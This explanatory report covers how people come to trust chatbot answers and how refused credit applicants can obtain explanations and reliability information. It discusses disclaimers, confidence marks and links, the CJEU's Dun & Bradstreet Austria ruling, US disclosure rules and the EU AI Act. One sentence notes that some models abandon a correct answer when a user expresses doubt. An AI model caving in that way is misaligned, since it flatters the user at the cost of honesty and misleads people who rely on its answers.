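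Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who understood chatbots least trusted them most and were the most confident that they knew when to rely on them. The cards narrowed the gap in trust. They also shifted people's preferences between chatbots and ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with a disability or condition, but people still preferred chatbots for emotional companionship.

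Nobody in the experiment had to decide whether a particular answer was right, so the results don't show whether trust fell by the right amount. They also don't show whether the standard disclaimer has any effect, because no group went without it. The cards also required far more attention than a line of small print, because readers had to wait five seconds at each one and then rate its importance.

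A warning that appears under every answer doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so it can make people more careful but can't help them choose which answers to check. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20. With only the general warning, a user who picks answers at random will find about four errors. If the chatbot also marks 20 answers as doubtful, and ten of those are wrong, a user who checks the marked answers will find ten errors in the same time.

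The marks in this example have an AUROC of 0.69, which doesn't require an unusually good model. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUROC of models' confidence on realistic factual questions mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The user still misses the ten errors that the chatbot didn't mark, and might be less likely to look for them than someone who had seen no marks. A general warning is useful for those errors, but it can't replace the marks.

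### Links as a rival signal

A link to a source lets the reader check a particular answer, though it doesn't indicate the model's confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and a different group of co-authors tested the effect of such links. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each, with two possible answers per question, such as whether Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population. Participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot, and half of these were wrong. The answers came with three links, a paragraph of explanation, both or neither.

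| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed more with the wrong answers in the first row because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong on their own.)

Links alone helped people rely on answers more appropriately both times. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, much as longer explanations raised confidence in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. One such answer said that Brazil had more than two thirds of the continent's people, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

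When the chatbot was wrong, adding links also raised people's confidence in their own final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though more than two thirds of those answers were still wrong. People clicked on the links only about a quarter of the time, and many treated their presence as a sign of quality. All the links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, whereas people interviewed by Warren and colleagues described links to websites that didn't exist.

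A confidence score takes a second to read, but it can't be better than the model's ability to estimate its own errors. Checking a link takes a few minutes and can expose a mistake even when the confidence score was high. The two could work together, with low confidence prompting the reader to open the link. The 2024 experiment gives this some support, since people in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. No study described here has tested the combination with accurate confidence levels.

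### Checking in real conversations

People say they check chatbots' answers. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, about 95% reported doing so at least sometimes. Such reports need caution, because in the 2024 experiment people who saw the AI's answers said they had used its links for 64 to 72% of questions, but clicked on one for only 31 to 35%. (Some may have read the title of a link and counted that.)

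*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, dating from 2023 to 2025. Unlike the volunteers in the experiments, these users brought their own questions. In about 369,000 exchanges, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies by whether the user accepted the answer, checked it (for example, "What is your source?") or challenged it by claiming it contained an error or proposing a correction. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers and accepted the rest.

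Almost a third of the answers (31.9%) referred to research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The real gap was probably smaller, because the saved conversations sometimes omit sources that the app displayed. Still, many users evidently read claims about what "research shows" with no obvious way to find the research.

Users tended to check and challenge answers more when the chatbot expressed uncertainty, with the pattern leaning slightly towards checking. This leaning was clearer when users had asked for technical help. The pattern fits the experiments, but chatbots also hedge more on difficult questions, where users might have queried the answers anyway. Both collections consist of conversations that people chose to share. One human reviewer confirmed about nine in ten of the labels in a sample of checks and challenges.

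The records also leave out clicks and searches in another window, so a user who looked up the answer without mentioning it counts as having accepted it. The only checks they show are questions to the chatbot itself. A tenant who replies "Are you sure?" is asking the model that gave the deadline to state its confidence again, and some models abandon a correct answer when the user doubts it.

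## A credit refusal and the right to an explanation

A tenant who doubts a chatbot's answer can look up the rule, but someone who is refused a contract because of a credit score usually has to ask the company that calculated it for an explanation. The law determines how much that company must reveal. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled on what one such person in Austria, called CK in the judgment, was entitled to learn.

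### A contract for €10 a month

A mobile phone operator refused CK a €10-a-month contract. According to the judgment in her case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People subject to automated decisions have a right to this information under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

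The agency challenged the order in court. It had already told CK her score and said that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and it argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 a federal court found that the information she had been given wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The decision became final, but the agency told her nothing more. The city authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the decision because they thought the agency had already complied, so CK had to sue again.

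The Vienna court then noticed a contradiction. The information CK had received, including her score, suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose at a minimum:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula behind the score
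- the value it had given her for each factor
- the bands within which different data earn the same value, as when everyone aged 30 to 39 gets the same number of points.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the agency's account. With all this, she could have recalculated her score and seen whether the agency treated other people consistently. She still couldn't have told whether people with her score usually pay their phone bills, because the expert didn't ask for any record of who had paid.

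### What the Court held

The Court held that CK can require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of her data the agency used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this. The Court suggested that the agency might tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but left it to the Vienna court to decide whether that would be enough.

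CK can also obtain the credit profile the agency supplied to the phone operator. If it differs from the result she received, the agency has to explain how it arrived at the profile the operator used.

If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

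These rights apply to automated decisions, so a credit agency might object that the phone company made the decision. The Court had largely ruled out that argument in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, calculating a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on that score when making, carrying out or ending a contract with someone.

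Some legal commentary reads the 2025 ruling too broadly. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) tells companies that they must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas", but the Court said that an explanation doesn't necessarily require the full algorithm. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) is closer to the judgment when it advises "Don't disclose the algorithm, explain it". However, an authority or court that reviews the protected information may still let the applicant see some or all of it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* expects more work for the authorities and further questions about when and how companies should submit their secrets for this review.

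### Whether she can learn how reliable the score was

In a dispute like this, "accuracy" can refer to CK's data, the agency's explanation or the score as a prediction. The Court dealt with the first two. CK can check that the agency's data about her are correct, and she is entitled to an account of how it actually reached the score. But the judgment contains nothing about how well the score predicts whether someone will pay, and it doesn't entitle her to an error rate, an interval or any other statement of how far the score might be wrong.

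A lawyer could argue that the explanation should also cover how reliable the score is in the applicant's own case. The Court reasoned that people need an explanation to contest automated decisions effectively, and an applicant who doesn't know that a score is doubtful may not realise that it is worth contesting. This would extend the ruling, though, because the Court defined the explanation in terms of procedure and principles.

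The right to a copy of one's personal data may be more promising. If the agency had stored a reliability figure with CK's score, that figure would probably count as personal data about her, as the credit profile does. But the right only covers data that exist, and the judgment doesn't require an agency to calculate such a figure, so a company that never measures its uncertainty would have no figure to provide.

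An explanation of the kind the Court suggested can leave out a lot. Suppose a phone operator loses nine times as much on a customer who defaults as it earns on one who pays. It breaks even when the chance of payment is 90%, so it refuses everyone below that. Two applicants each get an estimate of 88%, and both learn that two more years at their present address would have raised it to 91%. They now know that they narrowly missed. But one estimate effectively rests on 5,000 similar customers and the other on 50. By the formula used earlier for patients' risks, the 95% intervals are:

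| Similar customers | Estimated chance of payment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 88% | 87% to 89% |
| 50 | 88% | 79% to 97% |

If the plausible values are normally distributed, there is about a one in three chance that people like the second applicant actually pay more than 90% of the time. For people like the first, the chance is practically zero. The second applicant therefore has a better reason to question the estimate itself, but both applicants get the same explanation.

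If the estimates are calibrated, 88 of every 100 people whom the operator refuses at this score would have paid, so even the narrow interval doesn't mean that the first applicant wouldn't pay. Either applicant might win a review with evidence that the model didn't use, such as five years of paid bills.

### Reasons for refusal in the United States

In the United States, a fair-lending rule called Regulation B requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score, the range of possible scores and the main factors that counted against the applicant.

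That range shows where a score stands on the scale, but it is easy to mistake for a statement of uncertainty. An applicant who learns that their score is 640 on a scale from 300 to 850 can't tell from this whether they could as easily have scored 610 or 670, or how often people with that score repay. The reasons for a refusal can help an applicant correct a mistake or improve a later application. Like CK's explanation, though, they describe what lowered the score, not how well the score predicts repayment.

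### Accuracy figures under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose accuracy to the organisation that uses the system, rather than to the person affected. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), developers of high-risk systems must supply instructions that state the expected level of accuracy, how they measured it and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, and override it.

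When appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues rely on this requirement for their proposal to record model disagreement for each person. Their proposal would be useful, but the wording is a weak basis for a general duty. A developer writes the instructions before anyone knows who will apply for credit, so it can't include the reliability of each applicant's score. It could build the system to calculate this, but the article doesn't clearly require that.

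Article 86 gives the affected person a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. The decision doesn't have to be fully automated, so the right could help an applicant whose file a loan officer also read. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 doesn't mention accuracy, so the organisation could give an adequate explanation without passing on accuracy figures it has from the developer.

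It is also unclear how Article 86 would apply to a case like CK's. The right applies against the deployer, the organisation using the system. If a credit agency runs the system and sells only the scores, the phone company may not be a deployer, and the agency may say that it made no decision. The *SCHUFA* ruling dealt with a similar gap in the GDPR, but the CJEU would have to decide whether the same reasoning applies to Article 86.

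### When the European duties apply

The EU has postponed many of these duties. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements on accuracy and oversight will apply to the types of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. These include systems that assess creditworthiness, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For high-risk systems covered by product safety laws, the requirements will apply from August 2028.

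People may already have the right to demand explanations, because the postponement doesn't mention Article 86 and the Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. But a company could reply that its system doesn't yet count as high-risk, because the rules for classifying systems that way don't apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

The company could also argue that the amended Act does not cover its model. For a high-risk system on the market before the new date, the Act applies to operators only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model in use today could therefore remain outside the Act for years, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

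Technical standards are also late. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others. Developers therefore have little official guidance on how to measure accuracy, even for a system as a whole.

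The GDPR may change too. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a position on amending it, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the amendments aren't yet law.

### Whether the law should require a reliability statement

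The best argument for a duty to state reliability in each case is that it would help people decide whether to contest a refusal. The applicant whose estimate rests on 50 similar customers could ask for a review and offer more evidence. The duty would also force companies to measure uncertainty they can now ignore. Even so, a refused applicant first has to persuade someone to reconsider, while a patient who learns that a prediction is uncertain can often choose another treatment.

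A reliability figure could also prompt human review. The GDPR lets people ask for human intervention in many automated decisions, but they have to know about the right and use it. A company could instead send every refusal with a wide interval to a member of staff. Roth and colleagues' expert panel for disputed predictions would work similarly. Lenders already do something like this with house valuations, where a low confidence score may lead to a full appraisal.

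A serious objection is that applicants may misread the margin of error. Most readers in the trials by Holst and colleagues did not understand one. An applicant who reads "79% to 97%" may conclude that the company has admitted a mistake. A narrow interval could do more harm by discouraging someone with a good case. For example, if the agency has the wrong address for an applicant, the model may give a very precise estimate for the wrong person. CK's main problem was that two assessments contradicted each other, and an interval around either would not have explained why.

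Companies may also worry that applicants will game the system, which is a stronger objection to disclosing a formula than to disclosing an interval. An applicant who learns that two more years at an address would have changed the result knows what to claim on the next form. Learning that the estimate rests on about 50 similar customers would help them much less. Publishing intervals for many applicants could reveal where the model has little data, but one person's interval reveals very little.

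Companies might report uncertainty intervals that are too narrow if wide ones help customers challenge refusals. To detect this, regulators would have to compare the stated reliability with later payments, but a company has no payment records for the people it refused.

A duty to disclose could also leave the individual with most of the work. CK won a final court decision in October 2019, but more than five years later the CJEU was still deciding what the agency had to tell her. The contract at issue was worth €10 a month. Few people would persist for so long, and those who did might not be the ones with the least reliable scores. Similarly, the accused students had to produce drafts and notes to answer a detector's score.

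For these reasons, a duty to review doubtful refusals would probably help more people than a duty to print an interval on each letter. The company would calculate the uncertainty and act on it before refusing anyone, and applicants could still ask for the figure. But a reviewer who sees the original score may simply agree with it. None of the experiments on confidence signals described here involved people contesting a refusal, so nobody has shown that either duty would lead to better decisions.
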